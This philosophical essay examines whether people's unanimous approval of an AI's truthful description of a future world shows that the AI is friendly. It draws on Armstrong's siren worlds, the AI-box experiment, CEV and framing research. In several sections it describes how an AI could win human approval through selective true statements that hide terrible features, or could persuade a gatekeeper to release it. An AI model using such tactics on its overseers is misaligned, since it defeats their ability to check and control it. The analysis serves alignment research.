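# The "fully general mind hack": could a true description of an ideal world persuade everyone?

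## The claim and how the argument runs

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence act in ways that are good for people. One natural way to check whether a powerful AI meets that standard is to show people the future it would bring about and ask whether they want it. The argument called the "fully general mind hack" casts doubt on this check. It starts from the premise that if some possible future were good by everyone's standards, an accurate description of it ought to persuade everyone. The truth would then persuade people as reliably as the best trick could.

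Suppose engineers have a very capable AI, built so that it cannot lie. Before they let it act, they ask what world it would make, and it answers at length. They present the description to many people, including supporters of the project and others who came intending to vote against it. Everyone who hears it approves of that world.

Unanimous agreement based on true statements looks like about as good a permission as the engineers could ask for. But they would also expect everyone to agree if the AI had worked out how to steer its audience, and the ban on lying does not obviously rule that out.

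Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a case much like this one. Researchers have constrained an AI to perform every step honestly. It designs future worlds and presents them to human inspectors, each with a plan for getting there. If the inspectors approve of a world, the plan brings it about. Armstrong stipulates that the AI is evil and can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present. The engineers in the case above, by contrast, don't know what kind of AI they have and hope to find out from the vote.

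### Terms

A *friendly AI* is an AI whose actions are good for people, whether or not they seem so. A whole population could therefore be wrong about whether an AI is friendly. An *ideal world* is a possible future optimised for the values of everyone whose values are counted, rather than for looking good. A *listener* is anyone who receives the description and judges the world described.

*Approval* is the judgment that the described world should come about instead of the present course of events. Because this is a comparison, a listener might find that world delightful and still not approve of it. She might think that things are already heading somewhere better, or that the change would require giving up too much.

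An *approval test* counts an AI or its plan as friendly if people approve of the outcome they see. In a simple version from the discussion under Armstrong's post, people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result, and accept or reject it. Another participant mentions a related but more ambitious idea, which would use human opinion to define what an AI should aim at. The good world would be the one a human would favour after looking at it through some fixed "window". That participant does not think the idea is a viable alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

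The argument works only if a world's goodness is separate from people's approval of it, so that approval can check for goodness rather than define it. If approval made a world good, people could never approve of a bad one, and there would be nothing to argue about.

### The argument in steps

1. Some possible world is very good by the values of every listener.
2. It is possible to describe that world truly and in terms that every listener can understand.
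3. A listener who understands the description sees that the world serves her values.
4. People approve of what they see serves their values.
5. So the description persuades every listener.
6. Bad worlds can win the same verdict.
7. So approval does not show that an AI is friendly.

Step 5 introduces what we can call a *universal persuader*, a message that brings every listener in a stated group to the same verdict. The step follows from the four premises before it, provided we read them strictly.

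Premise 1 has to mean that there is a single world which all the listeners would find very good. The weaker claim, that each listener would find some world or other very good, is far easier to accept but isn't enough for the argument. Someone who wants the valley left wild and someone who wants a city in it each have a favourite future, but that doesn't give the engineers one future to describe to both. "Very good" also has to mean better than the present course of events by each listener's values. Otherwise a listener who compares the two, as approval requires, could still prefer the present course.

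Premise 2 requires the description to be both true and intelligible, and these requirements are in tension. A complete description of a world would be far too long for anyone to take in, so the writer must practise *selection*, choosing which true statements to include, their order and their form. Even if every statement in the description is true, as the premise requires, the description may therefore leave out true statements that matter.

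Premises 3 and 4 are about the listener. Premise 3 is that she understands the description and connects it with what she cares about. Premise 4 is that this recognition leads her to a verdict. A listener could recognize what she cares about in the description and still not reach the verdict, for instance because she distrusts the speaker and suspects that the account leaves something out. Either premise 4 has to rule out this case, or such a listener has to fall outside the stated group.

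Even if all of this is true, step 5 is only the claim that a certain message exists. It could be true even if nobody knew the message or could find it. The claim matters in practice when some system is capable enough to search for such messages, as the AI in the engineers' case presumably is.

### What the conclusion depends on

The argument needs premise 6, that bad worlds can also win universal approval, to get from step 5 to step 7. Step 5, that a true description of the ideal world can persuade everyone, is not a problem for the approval test by itself, because a working test should produce universal approval of the ideal world. Similarly, a medical test should come out positive for every patient with the disease, but that is only half of what it has to do. It fails if it also comes out positive for people who are well.

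Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much damage. In terms of odds:

odds of friendly after a yes = odds of friendly before × P(yes | friendly) ÷ P(yes | unfriendly)

If a friendly AI is one that offers the ideal world, step 5 sets P(yes | friendly) at 1. The engineers start, say, with even odds that the AI is friendly. If an unfriendly AI could never get a yes, a yes would prove the AI friendly. If an unfriendly AI got a yes half the time, a yes would raise the odds of friendliness to two to one, which is informative but a poor basis for handing over the future. If an unfriendly AI always got a yes, a yes would leave the odds unchanged.

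Step 7 can therefore be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that approval doesn't *prove* an AI is friendly, which follows if an unfriendly AI has some chance of offering a bad world that people would accept. The stronger claim is that approval isn't even *evidence* of friendliness, which requires that unfriendly AIs win approval as often as friendly ones do. The numbered argument supports only the weaker claim. Supporting the stronger one would require showing how often bad worlds win approval, and premise 6 is only that they can.

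Premise 6 is consistent with the premises about the listener, even though they say she recognises what serves her values and it says she approves of something that does not. She can be right about every good feature she is shown and still miss a bad one that the description leaves out or that lies too deep for her to see. Armstrong uses the term "siren world" for a future built to look irresistible while hiding terrible features, and his AI can offer one without any dishonest step. The argument would have a problem only if listeners had a complete description and fully understood it, and selection prevents both.

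Another oddity is that step 7 follows from premise 6 without steps 1 to 5. Even if no ideal world existed, bad worlds that win approval would still make the test unreliable. The first five steps block an obvious repair. The engineers might treat unanimity as a warning sign and reject any proposal that nobody can resist. But if step 5 is true, that rule would also reject the ideal world, so unanimous approval can't establish whether the AI is trustworthy.

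### Two readings of "mind hack"

A *mind hack* is an input that reliably produces a chosen verdict in a mind, whether or not the verdict is warranted. The phrase comes from computer security, where an attacker gives a program an input that makes it do what the attacker wants. People who apply the phrase to an ideal world can mean two different things.

On the bypass reading, the message secures agreement by going around the listener's judgement. Armstrong's example is a mind that is "hackable in the crude sense", perhaps by a series of coloured flashes. The flashes are not a reason for anything, and they would produce the same agreement for any world.

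On the merit reading, the message works on everyone because it is right. Armstrong also allows for something close to this when he supposes that there might be a standard of attractiveness that some worlds really meet and that nobody can resist. On this reading, the message works through the listener's judgement. If she says yes to an accurate account of a world that serves her values, she has been persuaded in the way people ordinarily hope to be.

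The readings differ in what would have happened had the world been bad. The flashes would still have worked, but an honest description would have had to change with the world, and a listener with sound judgement would then have answered differently. The engineers cannot make this comparison from the vote, because they see a yes under either reading.

A bypass technique and a true description of an ideal world also differ in how general they are. The strongest kind of bypass technique would let its holder make anyone agree to anything. The true description wins everyone's approval, but only for the world it describes. Premise 6 therefore needs its own argument, because having a universal persuader for the best world does not give anyone a universal persuader for a bad one. On the merit reading, I think the word "hack" too easily implies an accusation that the facts of the case do not support,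 although some accounts of manipulation do find fault with certain ways of using true statements.

Forum users also use the term in a sense that fits neither reading neatly. In a LessWrong exchange about powerful optimisation algorithms, one participant warned of "self-mindhacks", by which they meant seemingly convincing but false philosophical insights that lead the person who has them to give an AI the wrong goals or adopt a crazy philosophy. Such an insight persuades through the person's judgement, as a good argument does, but still leads to error. The other participant replied that nonsense in technical fields at least doesn't work. This is more reassuring for engineering, where a false idea tends to produce a machine that fails, than for values, where a mistaken view of what makes a world good may cause no failure that its holder would notice.

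### The AI-box experiment and the phrase

Much of the forum discussion about irresistible messages goes back to a game proposed by Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Some people had proposed making a dangerous AI safe by isolating it in a computer, able only to talk. The usual objection was that a superintelligence would talk its keeper into releasing it, and the usual reply was that no words could persuade someone who had firmly resolved to refuse. Yudkowsky offered to test that reply by playing the AI himself.

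In this AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky played the AI and talked with another player, the gatekeeper, over a text channel for a minimum period. The gatekeeper won by not letting him out. Gatekeepers could resist however they liked, including by flatly refusing or dropping out of character, as long as they kept talking. Yudkowsky staked $10 on the first game and $20 on the second, and the gatekeepers, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, won one, lost two, and stopped.

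The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so the public has only the rules, the results and a few remarks. Yudkowsky said he had used no special trick. One gatekeeper who kept the AI in the box wrote that he took the question of release seriously but never came close to letting it out.

In three of the five games, the gatekeeper released the AI, which is decent evidence that some people who feel sure they would refuse will give in. But two gatekeepers held out against the same player, so the games are poor evidence that a universal persuader is possible. Without transcripts, nobody outside the games can tell whether a good argument or something else persuaded the three who gave in. The games also did not depend on describing an ideal world, and the rules allowed the AI's player to make false statements.

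The phrase appears in the forum discussion of these games. A commenter called Nominull, trying to work out how Yudkowsky had won, doubted that he would use a "fully-general mind hack" to win a bet. Nominull meant the bypass kind, a way of making people do whatever he wanted, and argued that Yudkowsky could not have one because he still had to look for donors to his research institute. Yudkowsky objected that this assumed he had no ethics. Because Nominull was talking about control over people, the comment could be the source of the phrase but not of its use for the ideal-world argument. Who first used it that way is unknown.

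Nominull also argued that Yudkowsky could not simply have had a sound argument for release, one that would convince anybody who was thinking correctly. Such an argument, Nominull reasoned, would have convinced Yudkowsky too, and he would then have had no reason to see a gatekeeper's openness to persuasion as a weakness. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that Yudkowsky's long-term aim was to build an AI that people would trust enough to let out. There might well be a sound argument for releasing that kind of AI, and a gatekeeper who accepted it would not be making a mistake.

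## Whether one world can satisfy every listener

Premise 1 of the ideal-world argument is that there is one possible world every listener would find very good, and better than the present course of events. How plausible this is depends on whether the listeners are all possible minds, all humans, or only the people whose values the world's designers counted. The premise is false for all possible minds and doubtful for all humans. It can be true for a smaller group, depending on who is in it.

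### All possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from the number of possible minds. Humans share one brain architecture, so on a map of possible minds they would all fit in a tiny dot, while "artificial intelligence" covers nearly everything outside it. Even among minds whose whole design fits into a trillion bits, there are about two to the power of a trillion candidates. A claim about what all of them do is false if even one is an exception.

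His next post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), applies this to persuasion. He thinks that for any argument, some possible mind does not accept it. The large number of possible minds does not prove this by itself, because someone who believes in a universally compelling argument would say that all of them accept it. But Yudkowsky also shows how to build a mind that doesn't. Suppose a transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical system with an extra part that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. The second system also obeys the laws of physics, but it does not accept the argument.

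People who call a mathematical proof universally compelling mean that it would convince any rational mind, so one could object that the second system doesn't count because it is broken. Yudkowsky's example of a barrel of balls makes this objection harder to maintain. Two reasoners each see four red balls and one white ball come out, and both follow Bayes' rule. One gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red and the other 2/7, because they began with different beliefs about the barrel. We can call the second reasoner irrational, but then being rational includes starting with suitable beliefs, and "every rational mind" covers fewer minds than it first seemed to.

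Minds can also differ in their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal as long as it is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

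Armstrong argues mainly by spelling out what a critic would have to believe. The critic would have to believe that there is some goal no capable agent could have, that a society desperate to build such an agent would fail even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. He also considers oracles, superintelligent AIs that only answer questions accurately. Anyone with an oracle could connect it to a human-level AI that had the supposedly impossible goal. The human-level AI would ask what each available action would lead to and choose whichever served its goal best. Together the two would be a superintelligent agent with that goal, so a critic must also believe that nobody can build an oracle. Armstrong accepts that his arguments don't prove the thesis for AIs that people could actually build.

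Premise 1 fails if it has to cover all possible minds, even if some of those minds are never built. If one possible mind prefers some world to the present, another possible mind has exactly the opposite preferences, so no world can be better than the present for both.

### The Kantian reply

The orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view that reason alone does not settle what we should want. Philosophers in Kant's tradition reply that a sufficiently rational mind would give up some goals and adopt others. According to a LessWrong summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, Chalmers wrote in a 2010 article that if Kant was right, people will have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but the more rational the machine is, the better its values will be.

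Alan Gewirth gave one of the best-known arguments for this kind of view in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to act, so she must regard them as necessary goods and therefore claim a right to them. Her ground for the claim is simply that she is an agent. Other agents have the same ground, so to be consistent, she must respect their freedom and well-being too.

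The argument is weak where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips needs freedom to make them, and it can recognise that its rivals need freedom for their own projects without thinking that anyone has a right to anything. It would be ruthless if it resisted interference while interfering with its rivals, but it would not be contradicting itself.

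Armstrong also points out that the claim's plausibility depends on its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would come to share a morality, but absurd that all highly efficient algorithms would come to perform the same task. A Kantian can fairly answer that Kant didn't mean efficiency by "reason". But this answer limits the listeners to minds that respond to moral reasons, which excludes the efficient paperclip maker.

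A commenter under the LessWrong summary suggested that all AIs that reflect well on philosophical questions might reach a morality that humans would like, because the considered values of all evolved creatures agree. Another participant asked why creatures that evolved under different pressures should want the same things. The first commenter had given no reason to expect this and called the hypothesis improbable.

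Even a successful Kantian argument might not establish premise 1, because two people can agree to respect each other's freedom and well-being and still rank possible worlds differently. For example, one might want a valley left wild while the other wants a city built in it.

### Appealing to values that listeners already have

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a message meant to give every mind the same values. Persuading people with a description of an ideal world is easier, because each listener only has to learn that the world contains what she already cares about. A universal persuader could therefore exist for some groups even if no moral argument is universally compelling.

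A true description of one world can persuade a whole group only if that world serves every member's values and every member responds to accurate information about it. Two minds with opposite preferences fail the first condition as a pair, though each alone might be easy to satisfy. The system with the rigged transistor fails the second.

Humans differ from one another much less than possible minds do, and Yudkowsky allows that some sequence of arguments might compel every neurologically intact human. He gives his own AI-box argument as an example, but adds in a footnote that he is joking. Armstrong lists religious saints, serial killers and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions to show how widely human motivations vary. A single person who understood the ideal world and still preferred the present would make premise 1 false for "all humans".

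It is also easy to confuse a universal persuader with a supply of persuasive messages, one for each listener. In logical notation, with *m* for a message and *i* for a listener, the claims are:

- One message for all: ∃*m* ∀*i*, *m* persuades *i*.
- A message for each: ∀*i* ∃*m*, *m* persuades *i*.

If one message could persuade everyone, then each listener could be persuaded by some message, but the reverse doesn't follow. A speaker might tell one listener about wild valleys and another about cities, and each might approve without hearing what the other heard. If both messages are true of the same world, the speaker could combine them, but the listener who loves wild valleys might then object to the cities. Tailored messages could even win every vote for a world that some listeners would reject if they knew more about it, so their success is poor evidence that premise 1 is true.

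### Three listeners and three worlds

When listeners want different things, "optimised for everyone" can have more than one meaning. Suppose three listeners each value the present at 4, and an AI could bring about any of three worlds. Assume for now that we can compare the listeners' numbers. The last column shows the product of the listeners' gains over the present.

| | First listener | Second listener | Third listener | Total | Product of gains |
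|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | – |
| World A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | none: the third loses |
| World B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| World C | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 6 × 1 × 1 = 6 |

World A has the highest total, but the third listener would be worse off there than she is now. If she hears an accurate description and votes by her own values, she will reject World A. All three listeners would accept B or C.

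John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is the best-known argument for ranking worlds by a total. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a numerical utility represents them, and that an overall ranking made on behalf of the group satisfies the same axioms. Suppose also that the overall ranking ranks two lotteries equally whenever every person is indifferent between them. Then a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, represents the overall ranking. If the overall ranking also places one lottery above another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, all the weights can be positive.

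If every listener's weight is positive, any world they all prefer to the present has a higher weighted sum than the present. But a world can have a higher sum without every listener preferring it, because some people's gains can make up for another's loss, as in world A. An AI that followed Harsanyi's theorem exactly could therefore choose A and lose the vote.

The theorem does not fix the weights. If the third listener's utility counted for more than 4/3 as much as each of the others', B would have the highest weighted sum, but Harsanyi's conditions give no reason to weight her utility that heavily. Someone who did so to win her approval would be using that approval to decide which world was best, whereas the approval test is meant to check a world whose goodness doesn't depend on approval.

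John Nash's theory of bargaining, from 1950, takes what people have now as its starting point. The bargainers can reach any point in a closed, bounded and convex set of utility combinations, and they get a fixed "disagreement point" if they fail to agree. At least one available point is better for all of them than disagreement. Nash imposed four conditions on the solution:

- No other available point is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest.
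- If the bargainers' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero or the unit of anyone's utility scale does not change the outcome.
- Removing options that the bargainers would not have chosen does not change the outcome.

The only solution that meets all four conditions is the point that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. Nash proved this for two bargainers, and the result extends to any number.

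If the present is the disagreement point, B wins with a product of 18. Allowing lotteries over the present and the three worlds does not change this, because no mixture has a higher product. The result also stays the same if one listener uses larger numbers than the others. Doubling all of the third listener's numbers would double the products for B and C, so B would stay ahead, but the world with the highest total would change from A to B.

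Nash's solution suits an approval test better than a simple total does, because it never leaves anyone worse off than they are now. But it assumes that some outcome is better for everybody, which is part of what must be shown to support premise 1. If the third listener valued the present at 7, none of the three worlds would satisfy her, and neither would any lottery over them.

In the same example, if the AI described only world C, all three listeners would approve, although two of them would be better off in B. They would be right that C improves on the present, but their unanimous approval would not show that C was the best world the AI could have offered, or that it was very good for anyone except the first listener.

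### Preferences about other people

The three listeners might want different shares of the same resources. Conflict is harder to resolve when people care about how others live.

Amartya Sen's liberal paradox of 1970 concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group choice. Sen showed that no rule can do all of the following:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings and always identifies a best option among those available.
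- It ranks one option above another whenever everyone prefers it.
- It gives each of at least two people the final say, in both directions, over at least one pair of options.

His example has a prudish person, a lewd person and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, then to read it himself, and lastly for nobody to read it. If each person decides about his own reading, the prude's preference ranks "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it", and the lewd person's preference ranks "the lewd person reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both of them prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it. The ranking is circular, so whichever option the rule picks, another ranks above it.

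Sen's result shows that a world which protects personal freedom may not be the one its inhabitants would unanimously choose, though it does not rule out a world that both people prefer to the present. The designers of an ideal world could ignore people's preferences about one another's private lives, but the listeners would still vote based on those preferences.

If people care about rank, there may be no world that everyone would approve of. When everybody cares only about their place in a single ranking, nobody can rise unless someone else falls, so no world is better than the present for all of them. A world with many separate contests could let more people come first, but that would satisfy only those who want to win some contest rather than be above everyone else. People who also care about other things might accept a lower rank if they got enough of those things.

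Wanting others to suffer creates the same problem. If one listener wants only for another to do badly, and the other wants only to do well, every gain for one is a loss for the other. No world is ideal, in the sense premise 1 requires, for a group that includes both. The designers could ignore the malicious wish, but the person who has it would still be one of the humans, and the designers would not have counted everything that person values.

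### How coherent extrapolated volition handles disagreement

One way to deal with such wishes is to ask whether people would still have them after reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. The AI would then act on the predicted wishes that agree. The prediction step resembles full-information theories of value, which define a person's good by what she would want if she were fully informed.

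Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect more agreement among these wishes than among people's present ones. Some quarrels depend on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, and others come from impulses people would rather not have. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If Fred would reject the desire once his hatred faded, the AI should not count the killing among his wishes. Yudkowsky also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side wants the other to lose, while the goodwill of people such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up.

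Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many people's predicted wishes, without strong disagreement from others. It does not require unanimity. Wishes count for less when they are self-contradictory or hard to predict, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent a particular outcome than to steer everyone towards one. He began to revise these rules while still writing the paper, because he worried that requiring too much agreement would make it hard for people to replace the programmers' original procedure with a better one.

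The procedure would not force people's wishes to agree. It might show that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense, in which case the AI should stop, visibly and safely.

The procedure might also count everyone's values and still produce an agreement that some people would hate. Yudkowsky imagines that 80 percent of people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might adopt a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or they might exclude the other 20 percent from later decisions. He calls this a real possibility. He still declines to write a list of rights into the procedure, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. He would rely instead on some final check, such as a "last judge" who could switch the AI off.

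The agreement is also between extrapolated versions of the listeners, rather than the listeners as they are now. Yudkowsky describes extrapolated wishes as lying at different distances from a person's present self. The person would readily accept a short-distance wish if someone explained it. A medium-distance wish might seem obvious to her only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to her. A description could reveal short-distance agreement in one hearing, but agreement at greater distances might be real and still not win her vote.

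### Agreement on a near-best future

People who agree about many improvements may still disagree about where those improvements should lead. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, if it has at least 90 percent. They define these fractions using gambles. For example, a future is worth less than half as much as eutopia if an even chance of eutopia or extinction would be better than that future for certain.

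Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a seemingly obvious candidate for premise 1, a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who have abundant resources, are free to live as they like, and no longer fight wars. They argue that such a world could still lose most of the value available, even if everybody in it approved. If only conscious experience matters, its rich human lives might be a poor use of resources that could support far more bliss. But a future full of blissful machines would be wasteful if friendship and understanding also matter. The common-sense utopia might also treat digital minds badly, or contain far too few people or far too many.

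A toy model shows how one mistake could do so much damage. In it, the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, but one at the 75th percentile scores only about 0.034. A single factor near zero makes the product low, however high the others are. This result depends heavily on multiplying the factors, because if they were added, a high score on one could make up for a low score on another.

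Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether people would come to agree on the right target. Today people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is partly because these are useful for almost any goal. As technology improves, people will be able to pursue their ultimate goals more precisely, and those goals differ. A life designed for maximum pleasure might contain hardly any meaningful preferences, and might look quite different from one designed to satisfy preferences.

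Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who set out from the same place and walk 10 metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles, small differences in direction will have taken them far apart. The comparison is less persuasive if good reasons guide reflection, since walkers with the same destination get closer as they go. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that superintelligent advisers could correct many errors of fact and reasoning. They still expect that people with different starting points and methods of reflection might reach different conclusions without making any such error. Whether they are right depends partly on the dispute between Humean and Kantian views of reason.

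In their view, the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future is for some people to converge on the right values and then trade or compromise with the rest. This matters for premise 1 because everyone can approve of a compromise that isn't close to anyone's ideal. Suppose ten groups each value the future in proportion to the resources devoted to their own favourite use, and none minds what the others do. If they share the resources equally, each group gets a tenth of what it could have had by controlling everything. No group has then reached a mostly-great future by its own standards, but all ten might still greatly prefer the arrangement to the present.

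A future that achieves only a small fraction of the best possible value can still be very good. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a forum discussion of the essays, includes a warning against thinking of a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Our own world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. On this view, a listener could be right to find the common-sense utopia wonderful, even though it fell far short of eutopia.

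## Whether a true description would win approval

If premise 1 holds, one possible world is better than the present course of events by every listener's values. The engineers still need every listener to vote for it, and they rely on premises 2 to 4 to secure those votes. In these premises, someone describes the world truly and intelligibly, the listener sees that it serves her values, and she approves of it.

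### True, complete and understood

"Nobody in the city goes hungry" can be true of a city under permanent curfew. The speaker can add a hundred more true statements about its parks and hospitals without telling the listener about the curfew.

She needs a description that is complete as well as true. It can't include every fact, but nothing it leaves out should be able to change her verdict. She must also understand the description, which means working out from it what happens in that world to the things she cares about. A table of the position of every atom in the city at every moment would settle whether there was a curfew, but she could read it for a lifetime without noticing one.

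Premise 3 requires the description to be complete, although premise 2 doesn't include that condition. A listener who hears only a pleasant sample of a world can't tell whether the whole world serves her values. A true but incomplete description could persuade trusting listeners to vote yes, but cautious ones would hold back, with good reason.

A description is easier to make complete when the choice is familiar. Someone renting a flat can manage with a few dozen facts because she knows what tends to go wrong with flats and can ask about problems such as damp. Someone hearing about an unfamiliar world doesn't know what might go wrong with it, so she can't tell which important facts are missing.

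### What a fully informed person would want

The best support for premises 3 and 4 comes from philosophers who define a person's good by what she would want if she knew enough. If they are right, a person who had full knowledge of a world that is good for her would want it, more or less by definition.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how these theories develop. The simplest view is that something is good for a person if she desires it. But she might desire a strong drug because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so the theorist adds information about consequences. Information doesn't help someone who can't process it, so the theorist adds the ability to understand. To choose between two films, she would also need to know how each would affect her, which she can learn only by watching them. In the final version, her good is defined by the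 desires she would have if she had experienced every life open to her and reasoned faultlessly about how to get what she wants.

Richard Brandt built a theory of this kind around a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman's (1988) *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* explains that, in this theory, a thing is good if a person would still desire it after the procedure. She repeatedly and vividly pictures all the information that would affect her desires, drawing on the science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt called this reflection value-free because nobody tells her what she ought to want.

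In 1986, Peter Railton shifted the question from what a fully informed version of a person would want to what that version would want the actual person to want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote, gives an example of why the change was needed. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the starting time, but a fully informed version of her already knows it and has no desire to look it up. Connie Rosati later called the informed version an "Ideal Advisor".

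Loeb (1995) explains the appeal of tying a person's good to her own motives in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. If her good had no connection to anything that motivated her, it would be hard to say why she should care about it.

If Railton is right and the ideal world is good for the listener, her advisor would want her to want it. But premise 4 requires that she herself approve of it after hearing a description. The description must therefore either bring her close to her advisor's state of knowledge or pass on the advisor's verdict in a form she has reason to accept. Velleman, Sobel and Rosati objected to theories of a person's good, but most of their objections also bear on whether a description could do either.

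### The same facts in different words

Velleman objects that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she represents them. A patient considering an operation might think of a survival rate, a diagram of the incision or the recovery of someone she knows. Each could be accurate and vivid but leave her wanting something different. If so, there is no single answer to what she would want with full information until somebody chooses the form that information takes.

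Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) that people can choose differently between the same options when the options are described differently. They asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. These were the same options, since 400 die if 200 of the 600 survive, but only 22 percent of this group chose the first.

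Later studies found the same effect, though it was usually smaller. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers, with nearly 30,000 participants, found a small to moderate effect overall and large differences between experimental designs. The Many Labs project, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, repeated the disease problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants and found an effect roughly half the original size.

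Psychologists disagree about whether readers understand the two versions as equivalent. David Mandel argued in 2014 that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the first version is better news. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect persisted when they removed the ambiguity. Even if Mandel is right, a speaker can change listeners' judgments with true sentences that lead them to infer more than the sentences strictly mean.

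Step 5 of the argument can still hold, because it requires only one true description that persuades everyone, and framing gives a writer more descriptions to choose from. Framing is a bigger problem for premise 3. If a listener would approve of a world under one description but reject it under another that is equally true and complete, her approval is weak evidence that she has seen how good the world is.

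But the disease problem may exaggerate the danger. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a reader has little reason to prefer either, and the wording can decide her choice. If a world were far better than the present, she might approve of it under any fair description. Framing is more likely to matter when a world is much better in some ways and worse in others, or when reaching it carries a risk of disaster.

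### Comparing lives from one standpoint

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. As crazy88's post reconstructs it, his argument begins with the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent thirty years in a monastery can still move to a noisy city, but she will experience it as a former monk, not as someone who grew up there would.

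The best remedy Sobel can find is for the advisor to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is not much like living it, so she may misjudge the lives she remembers. She may also go mad, or grow so used to perfection that she thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as a person might think she would be better off dead after severe brain damage. A person's outlook also changes over time, so she has many possible advisors, who may disagree.

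Rosati makes a related point about lives that would turn us into different people. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness decides which sensibilities she will have. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

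Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and that her arguments do not affect any theory on which a person needs to know only as much as she is capable of knowing. The LessWrong post proposes an alternative based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, in which a computer simulates many versions of a person, each of whom has developed differently, and lets them vote and trade as a parliament. No member would have to live every life, so none would need amnesia, but none could compare her own life with all the others. The post suggests that this matters less for its project than for the philosophers Sobel criticizes, because it seeks a procedure that gives an AI a good enough estimate of what is valuable, while the philosophers want a definition of it.

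Someone listening to a description of a world is in a much worse position than any of these advisors. The world may contain billions of lives unlike hers, and she can judge them only from the description.

But she may not need to know how all those lives feel. If she cares mainly that people are healthy, free and glad to be alive, she can learn whether they are from an honest report. Premise 3 is fairly plausible for a world like Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, which consists largely of goods that people already recognise. It is much less plausible for a world where most of the value lies in experiences that no human has had.

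### Advice that a listener can use

Rosati also objects that the listener may not care what her advisor wants. Norlin describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and that empathy may make the advisor want her to be gentler. If the person has no empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

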